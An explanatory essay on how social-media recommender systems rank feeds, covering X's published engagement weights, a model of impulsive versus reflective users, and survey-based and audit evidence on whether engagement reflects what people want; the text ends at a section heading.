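# Whose judgment should define a healthy information diet when AI curates what people see

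## What a ranking system decides and what a healthy information diet could mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or articles, for a particular person. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, X, Netflix and Apple News all run one, and billions of people use such services every day. Nobody can look at everything on them, so the order largely determines what people see. An "information diet" is everything a person reads, watches and hears. People who call such a diet healthy or unhealthy usually assume that somebody can tell the difference, as a dietitian can with meals. Whether anybody can, and who that should be, depends first on what a ranking system does.

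### How a feed is built

Platforms build a feed in roughly four steps. They gather candidate items, predict how the user will respond to each one, combine the predictions into a score, and then filter and rearrange the items.

The system gathers candidates first because a large platform may hold billions of items, and running a big prediction model over all of them whenever someone opens the app would take too long. *TwERC* (2023), an account of Twitter's advertising system, explains that methods needing less computation therefore cut the pool to a few thousand items before the big model runs. The sources of candidates can be simple. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) describes a small ranker that merges the newest posts from accounts the user follows, the posts most popular with all users, and posts that similar users engaged with. X, formerly Twitter, does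 this on a larger scale. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that the company released in 2025 and found a pool of about 1,700 posts per request, some from followed accounts and some from strangers. A post that no source picks up cannot appear, even if the model would have scored it highly.

Next, a machine-learning model estimates the user's engagement with each candidate, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. It bases these estimates mostly on what similar users did with similar posts. The 2025 code covered 15 kinds of response. X published a newer version in August 2026, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that a developer who read it counted about sixty. They include replying, copying the link, muting the author, reporting the post, and the number of seconds spent looking at it.

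Sixty predictions do not make an order. To get one, the system multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

This weighted sum is the core of the system's objective, the quantity it is built to maximise. The sum can also include terms for quality. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula with weights of 3 for a comment, 10 for a share, −10 for the probability that an item is clickbait, and −7 for the probability that it is low-quality news.

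The last step adjusts the list as a whole. In X's August code, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The system then picks 50 posts to fill 35 places, because safety checks after the ranking will remove some.

### Same predictions, different order

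Suppose a ranking system has three candidate posts for a user: a friend's holiday photo, a jibe at a politician, and an explainer on the city budget. The model has predicted three responses to each. The figures are invented, except for the middle set of weights, which X published in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists these weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link.

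| Post | Like | Reply | Copied link | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 0.5, 5, 20 | Score with weights 0.5, 1, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | **0.321** | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Jibe at a politician | 10% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.182 | **0.49** | 0.17 |
| Budget explainer | 6% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.085 | 0.38 | **0.34** |

Equal weights put the photo first, while X's weights put the jibe first. Cutting X's weight for a reply from 5 to 1, with the other weights unchanged, puts the explainer first and the jibe last. The predictions are the same in all three cases and could be perfectly accurate. A better model would not settle which order is right, because the orders differ only in how much someone thinks each kind of response is worth.

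The published weights reflect that judgment only in part. Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will take an action. It does not count actions other people have already taken, although Hutchinson presents the weights as points per action, with one copied link equal to 40 likes. The weights also correct for rarity, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes, citing comments in the code. If users copy links one-fortieth as often as they press like, a weight 40 times larger gives the two actions equal influence on the score on average. The weight for a report is −234, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report lowers the score by about 0.02, while a 30% chance of a like raises it by 0.15. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes mistakes the weights for points per action. Each weight therefore combines a correction for rarity with a judgment of the action's value, and an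 outsider cannot separate the two without knowing how common each action is.

A company that runs experiments and keeps whichever weights bring people back most often is still making a value judgment, even if it claims otherwise. Somebody chose to maximise returning users rather than, say, what those users know about the city budget. A purely chronological feed also reflects a judgment, because it gives the most space to whoever posts most.

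The ranking system also values posts in ways other than through its weights. Bekavac and Mayer found in the older releases that in 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer runs those boosts, though the checkmark remains an input to the ranking model. The 2025 code also has places for labels such as "slop" and "low quality", which X's language model Grok attaches to posts, but the release doesn't define either term. The code includes extra routes into the feed for "evergreen" content, also without public criteria, but they are switched off in the released version.

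Platforms adjust their weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed after the 2023 release, and X has continued to do so. Mick, a marketer who follows each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, while the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. X also wrote a rule that gives a post soliciting replies no credit for the replies it is likely to get, though one switch is missing from the public code and Mick could not confirm that the rule is live. Somebody at X evidently decided that a solicited reply is worth less than a spontaneous one. That is a reasonable view about good conversation, but no amount of data on replies could have produced it.

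### Where the comparison with food breaks down

Nutrition advice gets its authority from outcomes that people can check. Someone who eats no vitamin C for a few months develops scurvy, and recovers after eating it again. Too much salt raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure leads to strokes. Nutrition scientists still disagree about many things, including saturated fat. But they broadly agree on judging diets by how long people live and which diseases they get, so a government can publish dietary guidelines without first settling what a good life is.

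Nobody has identified a condition caused by a lack of certain news in the way that scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C. Several outcomes might serve as measures of a healthy information diet, but each has a difficulty that blood pressure doesn't have as a measure of physical health.

Accurate beliefs come closest to an objective measure of a healthy information diet. Researchers can quiz people on claims with settled answers and see whether a different feed improves their scores. But somebody has to pick the questions, and much political argument is about questions with no settled answer, such as how many immigrants a country should admit.

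Time well spent is something only the person can report, and the report may differ between midnight and the next morning.

It is fairly easy to test what people know about public affairs, but it is a political question how much citizens need to know, and whether they need to know about their town, the nation or a war abroad.

Civil relations between groups can also be measured. Survey researchers ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards their own political side and towards the other, and call the gap between the two ratings affective polarization. A small gap is not always healthy, however. People may be calm because they have not heard about a serious wrong done to them.

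The four can also conflict. Someone who follows a war closely will probably know more about it and enjoy the evening less.

The closest this field has come to a panel of dietitians is *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose contributors came from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They merged several existing lists of values and had about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and civil society groups, rate how important each value was for a given kind of recommender. Some values on the resulting list conflict, such as free expression and safety, and the paper expressly does not present the list as universal. The evidence behind dietary guidelines is also firmer than the evidence on how social media recommendation affects adolescent well-being, polarization and news consumption, which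 the paper describes as mixed.

Stray and colleagues doubt that platforms can avoid defining a healthy information diet by only removing harmful content. Few people defend showing users fabricated news, but a ranking system needs an objective, and a rule against false stories doesn't determine which of the thousands of true ones should come first. Similarly, demanding that platforms stop optimising for engagement leaves open what they should optimise for instead.

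The diet metaphor works well in part because a diet is healthy or unhealthy as a whole, over weeks, rather than because of a single biscuit. Exposure diversity, meaning the variety of topics, sources or viewpoints a person actually sees, is also a property of the whole. Ranking, however, mostly scores items individually. X's model scores each post without reference to the others in the batch, and only later adjustments deal with the mix. A platform that cares about exposure diversity therefore has to act on the whole list or on what a person sees over a week. The metaphor also works because what appeals to people can differ from what benefits them, in information as in food, since clicks may be poor evidence of what people want.

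### Healthy for the person or for the public

Information is more like vaccination than food in one respect, because what someone reads affects everyone who shares an election, an epidemic or a neighbourhood with them, while what someone eats mainly affects that person.

An information diet can be good for individuals but bad for the public, or the reverse. A man who never looks at local politics and spends his evenings on woodworking videos may be well served. His vote would hardly ever have decided anything, so his ignorance does him almost no harm. But if the whole town does the same, nobody notices when the council misspends the budget. Conversely, steady reporting on distant atrocities may be good for a country's foreign policy but make the people who read it miserable.

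Stray and colleagues argue that attending only to individual well-being can leave society worse off, and that individual and social effects often appear on different timescales. Entertainment satisfies a user immediately, whereas the benefits of an informed public take much longer to arrive. A platform that compares user satisfaction in a two-week test of a new ranking will tend to miss the social effects, partly because they are slow and partly because they fall on people outside the test.

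Social health is also the more contested of the two. An adult has a fair claim to say what is good for them, but no one person has the same claim to say what is good for the public. People who want different things from politics will also describe a healthy public differently. For example, an activist may consider an argument healthy that a moderate considers dangerous.

### Standard, authority and signal

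Disputes about feeds often confuse three questions. The first is what standard a selection of information must meet to be good. The second is who has the authority to set that standard, or whose judgment decides it. The third is what signal a system can record to estimate how well a selection meets the standard.

A hard case from Stray and colleagues shows why it helps to separate the questions of standard, authority and signal. Suppose a user asks for dieting videos, the platform can infer that the user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that such videos make people with eating disorders worse. Should the system withhold them? The question about the standard is whether the user's health or the user's request should count. The question about authority is whether the user, a doctor, a legislature or the company should decide that. The question about the signal is whether viewing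 history can reveal an eating disorder reliably enough to act on. Someone could believe that health should come first but object to the company deciding it, or trust the company but doubt the inference.

Companies currently hold most of the authority over what people's feeds show, within limits that legislatures set. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, and requires the largest to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. It also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their design creates for elections and public debate, as Bekavac and Mayer explain. Laws can also directly affect which posts are recommended. X's August code contains a filter, written to comply with Brazilian electoral law, that removes certain posts from recommendations during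 the country's 2026 elections. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, ask why companies should decide how people experience these apps at all. If users made that decision instead, each would still have to decide what a good feed is.

Signals should likewise be separated from their interpretation. A platform can measure that someone spent twelve seconds on a video, but Brown notes that this might reflect enjoyment, hate-watching, or a spouse who started talking, and the platform makes a further choice when it assumes one of these explanations.

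Five candidates recur in the debate over whose judgment should count, some of which start from a signal and one from an authority.

- Revealed preference is what a person is taken to want on the evidence of what the person does, so a good feed holds the items that the user will click, watch or answer.
- Stated preference is what people say they want when a survey, a rating button or a settings page asks them.
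- Reflective preference is what a person would endorse after informed and unhurried thought.
- Bridging favours items that people who usually disagree both approve of, as X's Community Notes does with notes that users write on misleading posts.
- Editorial and public-interest standards rest on the professional judgment of editors, or on a legal duty to serve the public such as the one that binds the BBC.

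## Clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people want

Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, established at a workshop with staff from seven of them. The usual justification is revealed preference, an idea borrowed from economics. Applied to a feed, the argument is short:

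1. People choose what they want.
2. Engagement records what they choose.
3. So a feed that maximises engagement gives people what they want.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict children. He described an assumption that people use a valuable product more "because it's useful to them", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Mark Zuckerberg quizzed on kids’ Instagram use in social media trial* (2026). In the fuller quotation in the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, he distinguished this from telling a team to increase time spent. Meta did once set such goals, but Zuckerberg said in a deposition that the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017 (Lee, 2026, *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*).

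A platform that ranks by engagement has to infer value from use. The assumption that people use valuable things more is plausible, but it doesn't justify that inference, because people also use habit-forming things more. When the plaintiff's lawyer asked Zuckerberg whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive, he replied that he wasn't sure what to say to that and didn't think it applied.

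### Do people choose what they want?

Clicks and viewing time often show what people want. Someone who searches for a bread recipe and opens one almost certainly wants a bread recipe. The evidence is more doubtful when people choose in passing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them without noticing, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may hope that the host will move the bowl out of reach but keep eating if it stays. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely assume that the guest wanted more.

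Facebook has found the same pattern in its own data. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer posts get to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with them, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found something similar on Twitter.

Defaults also make behaviour hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72% did, but 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them. If behaviour revealed a settled preference about like counts, the two figures would be close. Many people probably don't care enough to open the settings page, so a platform would be wrong to read their inaction as a wish to see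 like counts.

Regulators have also begun to question this premise. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings categorically false.

### Does engagement record a choice?

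Even a person who knows exactly what they want may leave a misleading record. Besides hate-watching, Brown lists several attitudes that fit the same recorded view of a video. The user may have watched only because the video was eye-catching, and have no preference for more like it. If the feed offers two kinds of video, they may think this kind a waste of time and want the other, or think both a waste of time and want a third kind that the feed has never shown them. This last case is a particular problem because a choice reveals at most which available option someone prefers.

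The record also favours some kinds of behaviour over others. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour accurately will therefore learn them best. Lerman calls the result functional misalignment, a structural mismatch between what an algorithm optimises and what people want, need or value. It can arise without anyone intending it, and the system may be working as designed.

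Lerman's next mechanism is feedback. What people clicked yesterday affects what they see today, which affects what they can click. The MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, showed how much this can matter even without personalisation. Participants rated songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead became more visible, which extended their lead. Under identical conditions, the same song did well in one run and badly in another, and its quality was a poor guide to its success. The download counts therefore partly reflected the ranking itself. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports a related complaint that the European Commission made in November 2026. The Commission found that the more a user interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok's feed recommends. These findings,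 too, are preliminary.

Lerman also attributes rising polarization and worsening adolescent mental health to the same process at scale, but the evidence for that is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They caution that such experiments can miss society-wide effects, for instance those that come through changes in what publishers produce. Lerman's paper proposes a framework without testing it, so the evidence for collective effects has to come from other studies. The claim that the records are biased needs much less support, because it requires only that some reactions be easier to observe than others.

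### A model of the user who stays too long

Kleinberg and colleagues turned the chip bowl into a mathematical model, in which a user goes through a stream of items one at a time. They split the user into an impulsive part, "system 1", and a reflective part, "system 2". System 1 responds only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe what happens:

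- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts. After that, further items are worth nothing to it.
- **W** is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time that one item takes, such as sleeping.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span.
- **p** is the probability that an item makes system 1 go straight on to the next one. They call this moreishness.

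A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested and the user gains v − W per item. Interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second phase system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to trigger system 1. The probability of at least one surplus item is p, of at least two p², and so on, and the sum p + p² + p³ + … equals p/(1 − p). Each surplus item costs the user W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

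expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away, and both length and value are zero.

Suppose W = 1 and v = 2, so each item is worth twice as much as the alternative while interest lasts. The table compares five feeds.

| Feed | p | q | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
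| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | **19** | **1** |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Not moreish, with a longer span | 0 | 18/19 | **19** | **19** |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of 19 items. On the very moreish feed, the user enjoys ten items and then sits through nine more, while on the feed with the longer span, the user enjoys all 19. A platform that measures only session length would record both as the same improvement over a session of ten.

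Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare, but it still goes wrong because it infers their welfare from their behaviour. A browser plugin that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it had only the same data.

The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit overnight. With q at 0.9, the net value of a visit is 10 − p/(1 − p), which reaches zero when p is 10/11, or about 0.909. If p rises any further, the user expects to lose by visiting. System 2 can't end a session while system 1 keeps reaching for the next item, so its only protection is not to open the app. Average session length then drops from 20 items to zero. Until the user quits, each increase in moreishness looks to the platform like greater satisfaction.

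A platform that adjusted p to get the longest sessions would set it to 10/11, where a visit leaves the user no better off than staying away. Even this is a fairly generous picture of engagement, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth. Someone who underestimated the pull of the feed would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, an assumption that philosophers examine in accounts of the reflective self.

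### When longer sessions are a good sign

Gripping items are often good, so it doesn't follow that platforms should make their feeds as dull as possible. Suppose that as p rises from 0 towards 1, the value of each item also rises, from 2 towards 3, with q still at 0.9. The net value of a visit then rises from 10 to a peak of about 14.7 when p is 0.68, before falling to zero when p is about 0.95. Session length increases throughout, so a platform could not tell from it when the peak had passed.

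Maximising engagement can also give people a worse feed when impulse plays no part. Suppose one feed has concise tutorials, with v = 3 and q = 0.9, and another has padded ones, with v = 1.5 and q = 0.95. In both, p is zero, so system 2 makes every decision. The concise feed holds people for 10 items and gives them a net value of 20. The padded feed holds them for 20 items and gives them 10, because it takes them longer to learn what they came for. People here choose what they want from what is on offer, and engagement records their choices, so both premises of the revealed-preference argument are true. Its conclusion still doesn't follow, because maximising engagement favours the padded feed.

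Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model engagement and welfare can diverge in only these two ways. The feed that maximises engagement either is more moreish than the best feed for the user, or has a longer span and less valuable items. They also prove a converse that favours the platforms. If no available item is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising welfare. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05 and every item is worth almost exactly 2, the user loses at most about 0.1 on a visit worth 10 or more. So whether engagement is a good guide depends on the content, and a platform might reasonably trust it for woodworking videos but not for political quarrels. Facebook seems to have reached a similar view in 2021 when, as Cunningham and colleagues note, it stopped treating the likelihood that people would comment on or share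 a political post as a reason to promote it.

### What engagement does get right

Defenders of engagement can point out that people use engagement-ranked feeds more than chronological ones. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users with chronological feeds also come back less often, and that the difference lasts for months or years.

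Whether people return to a feed is better evidence of what they want than how long they stay. In the model, system 2 decides whether to visit, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Someone whose alternative to the feed is worth 1.1 per item instead of 1 would avoid the very moreish feed in the table, because a visit would now leave them 0.9 worse off. The same person would still gain 17.1 from visiting the feed with the longer span. Across a population whose alternatives vary, the better feed therefore draws more people, even though sessions on the two feeds are equally long.

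But a user's return shows only that the feed beats whatever else they could be doing, and the very moreish feed does that for anyone whose alternative is worth 1. The comparison with chronological feeds also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ranked feeds in these experiments used many factors besides predicted engagement.

Shopping offers some further support. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings left shoppers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers did, though some gained much more than others. They measured this by consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay. Economists usually estimate that from people's choices, so the result partly depends on the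 assumption a sceptic would question, that choices show what people want. People also tend to think harder about spending money than about watching another video.

Some kinds of engagement are also more informative than others. Participants in a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues had found that actions that take effort or show clear intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to be better signs that a user will return. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count viewing time as well. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people came back.

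### Surveys and quality scores

Platforms can also reply that they no longer rely on engagement alone. Most of them give weight to quality scores, which rate an item independently of who is looking at it. The scores come from paid raters or from software trained on people's ratings. Using them can reduce engagement in the short run and increase it later, so a two-week test can lead a company to the wrong conclusion. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality scores from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

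Five of the seven platforms at the workshop also asked users about individual items, for instance whether a post was worth their time. Few users see these questions, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation in those answers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive".

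This argument defends the platforms well but revealed preference poorly. A company that asks users whether a post was worth their time has accepted that watching it doesn't prove it was. Quality scores rely on someone else's judgment, since somebody has to tell the raters what counts as trashy. If a company keeps only the quality measures that bring people back over two years, it is still judging by behaviour, just over a longer period. It may instead keep them to satisfy advertisers or regulators, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the motives, and then it is no longer going by what users want.

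### What it costs to retrain a feed

The last reply is that users can correct the feed themselves by scrolling past what they dislike, because the system will learn from this. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes what this requires of users.

In the simplest version, there are two types of item. Item a is tempting and holds people longer once they start, while item b is more rewarding for the user in question. The algorithm is designed for long engagement and shows a by default because enough other users prefer it. Our user can refuse a, which lets the algorithm infer what kind of user this is, but refusing means giving up the reward from a.

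Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the user cares about later recommendations. Suppose each step into the future multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. Accepting a every time is worth r(a)/(1 − γ). Refusing once and then getting b every time is worth γr(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali expresses this as a minimum horizon, roughly the number of recommendations that the user must take into account:

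1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

If the tempting item, a, is worth 5 and the better item, b, is worth 10, the user must look more than 2 recommendations ahead to turn down the tempting one. If a is worth 9, the user must look more than 10 ahead. Users who don't look that far ahead accept the tempting item every time, and the algorithm ends up training them. This is a problem for the reply, because people who scroll on impulse are presumably not planning ten videos ahead.

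Real users probably have to give up more. One refusal is enough here because Shirali assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves and that users know what each item is worth to them. If it took five refusals to show the algorithm what a user wants, the same calculation with rewards of 10 and 9 would give a required horizon of about 48.

Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can help. It lets users watch some of the tempting items while still showing that they want something else. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 9, the effort of clicking subtracts 0.5, and the tempting item holds people twice as long as the other. The minimum horizon then falls from 10 to 6. The click helps less when the temptation is stronger. If the tempting item holds people ten times as long, the minimum horizon falls only to 9.6.

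Many apps already have such buttons, but most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. At Facebook in 2022, people gave about 200 positive reactions for every negative one. Still, when Facebook used signals such as a click on the X in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common.

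## What users say they want

If clicks are doubtful evidence of what people want, a platform can ask people directly. It can ask about one item ("Is this post worth your time?") or about a kind of content, such as political news. People can also state their preferences by pressing a button such as Facebook's Show More or Show Less. Meta has found that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same. The two responses don't necessarily conflict, since the like may be a courtesy to friends, who can see it, while only the platform sees the request.

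By this standard, a good feed contains the items its user would say they want to see if asked. The user still decides what is good, as with revealed preference, but the platform relies on the user's answers instead of their behaviour.

### How a few answers shape everyone's feed

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook predicts most users' survey answers from the few it collects. Each day Facebook shows a random sample of people watching Reels, its short videos, one question: to what extent does this video match your interests, from 1 to 5? It uses the answers as follows:

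1. It reduces each answer to a yes or a no, and gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who are less likely to reply.
2. It trains a small model to predict the answer. The inputs include the predictions that the main ranking model already makes about the viewer's behaviour.
3. It runs the small model for all users and adds the result to the ranking score. Videos with a high predicted interest get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down.

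When Facebook used a rule of thumb to match videos to people's interests, viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches. They agree with 63.2% of the new model's matches, so more than a third are still wrong. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Engagement also rose by 5.2%, so Meta didn't have to sacrifice it to get better survey ratings.

A small share of users produces most of the engagement on a platform, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so surveying a random sample represents the other users better than counting clicks does. But the answers are so sparse that the model has to infer most people's wishes from their behaviour. Suppose two people watch every celebrity video to the end, but only one would say they want more. If nothing else in their records separates them, the model predicts the same answer for both. Some platforms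 at the workshop had also found that how well a single model worked depended on the subject, for example cats or politics.

### The wording of the question

Users often answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?", and "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Would this post make people angry?" The rating scale also affects their answers. Several workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 out of 5, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube responded with a scale that ran from "not good", the only negative option, to "absolutely outstanding".

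Whoever writes the question therefore shares in the user's authority. Several platforms tried different wordings until the answers correlated with quality measures they already used. A company can use this method to find a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook already had a standard and picked a question that would lead users to agree with it.

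Questions about single items also don't show what people think of the feed as a whole. Someone may say they want to see each of ten posts about the same scandal and still not want all ten. Platforms also ask about whole visits. In 2023, for example, YouTube asked people whether their homepage had too many clickbait videos or too few from new channels. But most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for a test to detect reliably, so a platform can hardly use that measure to choose between two versions of a feed.

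### An audit of Twitter's feed

Asking people what they want is worthwhile only if their answers differ from their behaviour. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 and published the results in 2025. They recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their view of each side. Finally, they answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see tweets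 like it. Some people took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. The SD measures how much participants differed from one another on the chronological feed. Tweets hostile to the other political side were 0.24 SD more common, making up 11.6% of the total, up from 8.5%. Readers also came away with a worse view of the other side (by 0.17 SD) and a slightly better view of their own (by 0.08 SD). They felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

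Participants rated tweets in the engagement feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the engagement feed, so for political tweets, time spent and stated preferences favor different feeds. The disagreement is modest, however. With yes scored as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, political tweets averaged 0.47 in the engagement feed and 0.52 in the chronological one, and participants answered yes far more often than no in both.

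### A feed built from answers

Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third feed. They pooled the tweets each participant had rated, scored them 1, 0 or −1 as above, and kept the ten with the highest scores. With only three possible scores, ties were common, and the researchers broke them at random. In a fourth feed, they subtracted half a point from any tweet hostile to the other side. Half a point is too little to push a tweet the user wants below one the user is indifferent to, so the penalty only breaks ties.

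| Average per feed | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Reader wants such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The last row shows little by itself, because the researchers selected the tweets in the last two feeds for that quality. The stated-preference feed was calmer than the engagement feed, but slightly angrier and more hostile than the chronological one.

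The stated-preference feed was less hostile than the engagement feed mainly because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. Of all the feeds, the stated-preference feed also had the largest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the smallest from the other. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which using stated preferences instead of engagement reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference and not only a reflex.

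When users rated tweets equally, ranking the less hostile ones higher cut attacks on the other side to 17% of political tweets without lowering users' ratings. Many users evidently wanted some other tweet just as much as the attack. But the researchers chose this tie-breaking rule without users asking for it, and they could instead have favoured local news or jokes.

The pool of tweets was very small because each person had rated only about twenty, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both original feeds, so the new feed kept more than half of the pool. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find polite ones from the other political side that readers would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit captured single moments rather than the effects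 of months of use. Twitter has since become X and changed its ranking code repeatedly, so the percentages describe the feed of early 2023.

Newer data suggest that the mismatch persisted after Twitter became X. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They compared the importance each person attached to 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, with the values a language model detected in posts. The accounts people followed broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among the posts from those accounts, the values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans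 was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that did not. X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, so arguing with a post may bring more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues had engagement data from only 149 people and did not test this explanation experimentally. General values are also an imperfect guide to what someone wants to read, since a person who cares deeply about others may well want to read about cruelty.

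### What people say platforms should promote

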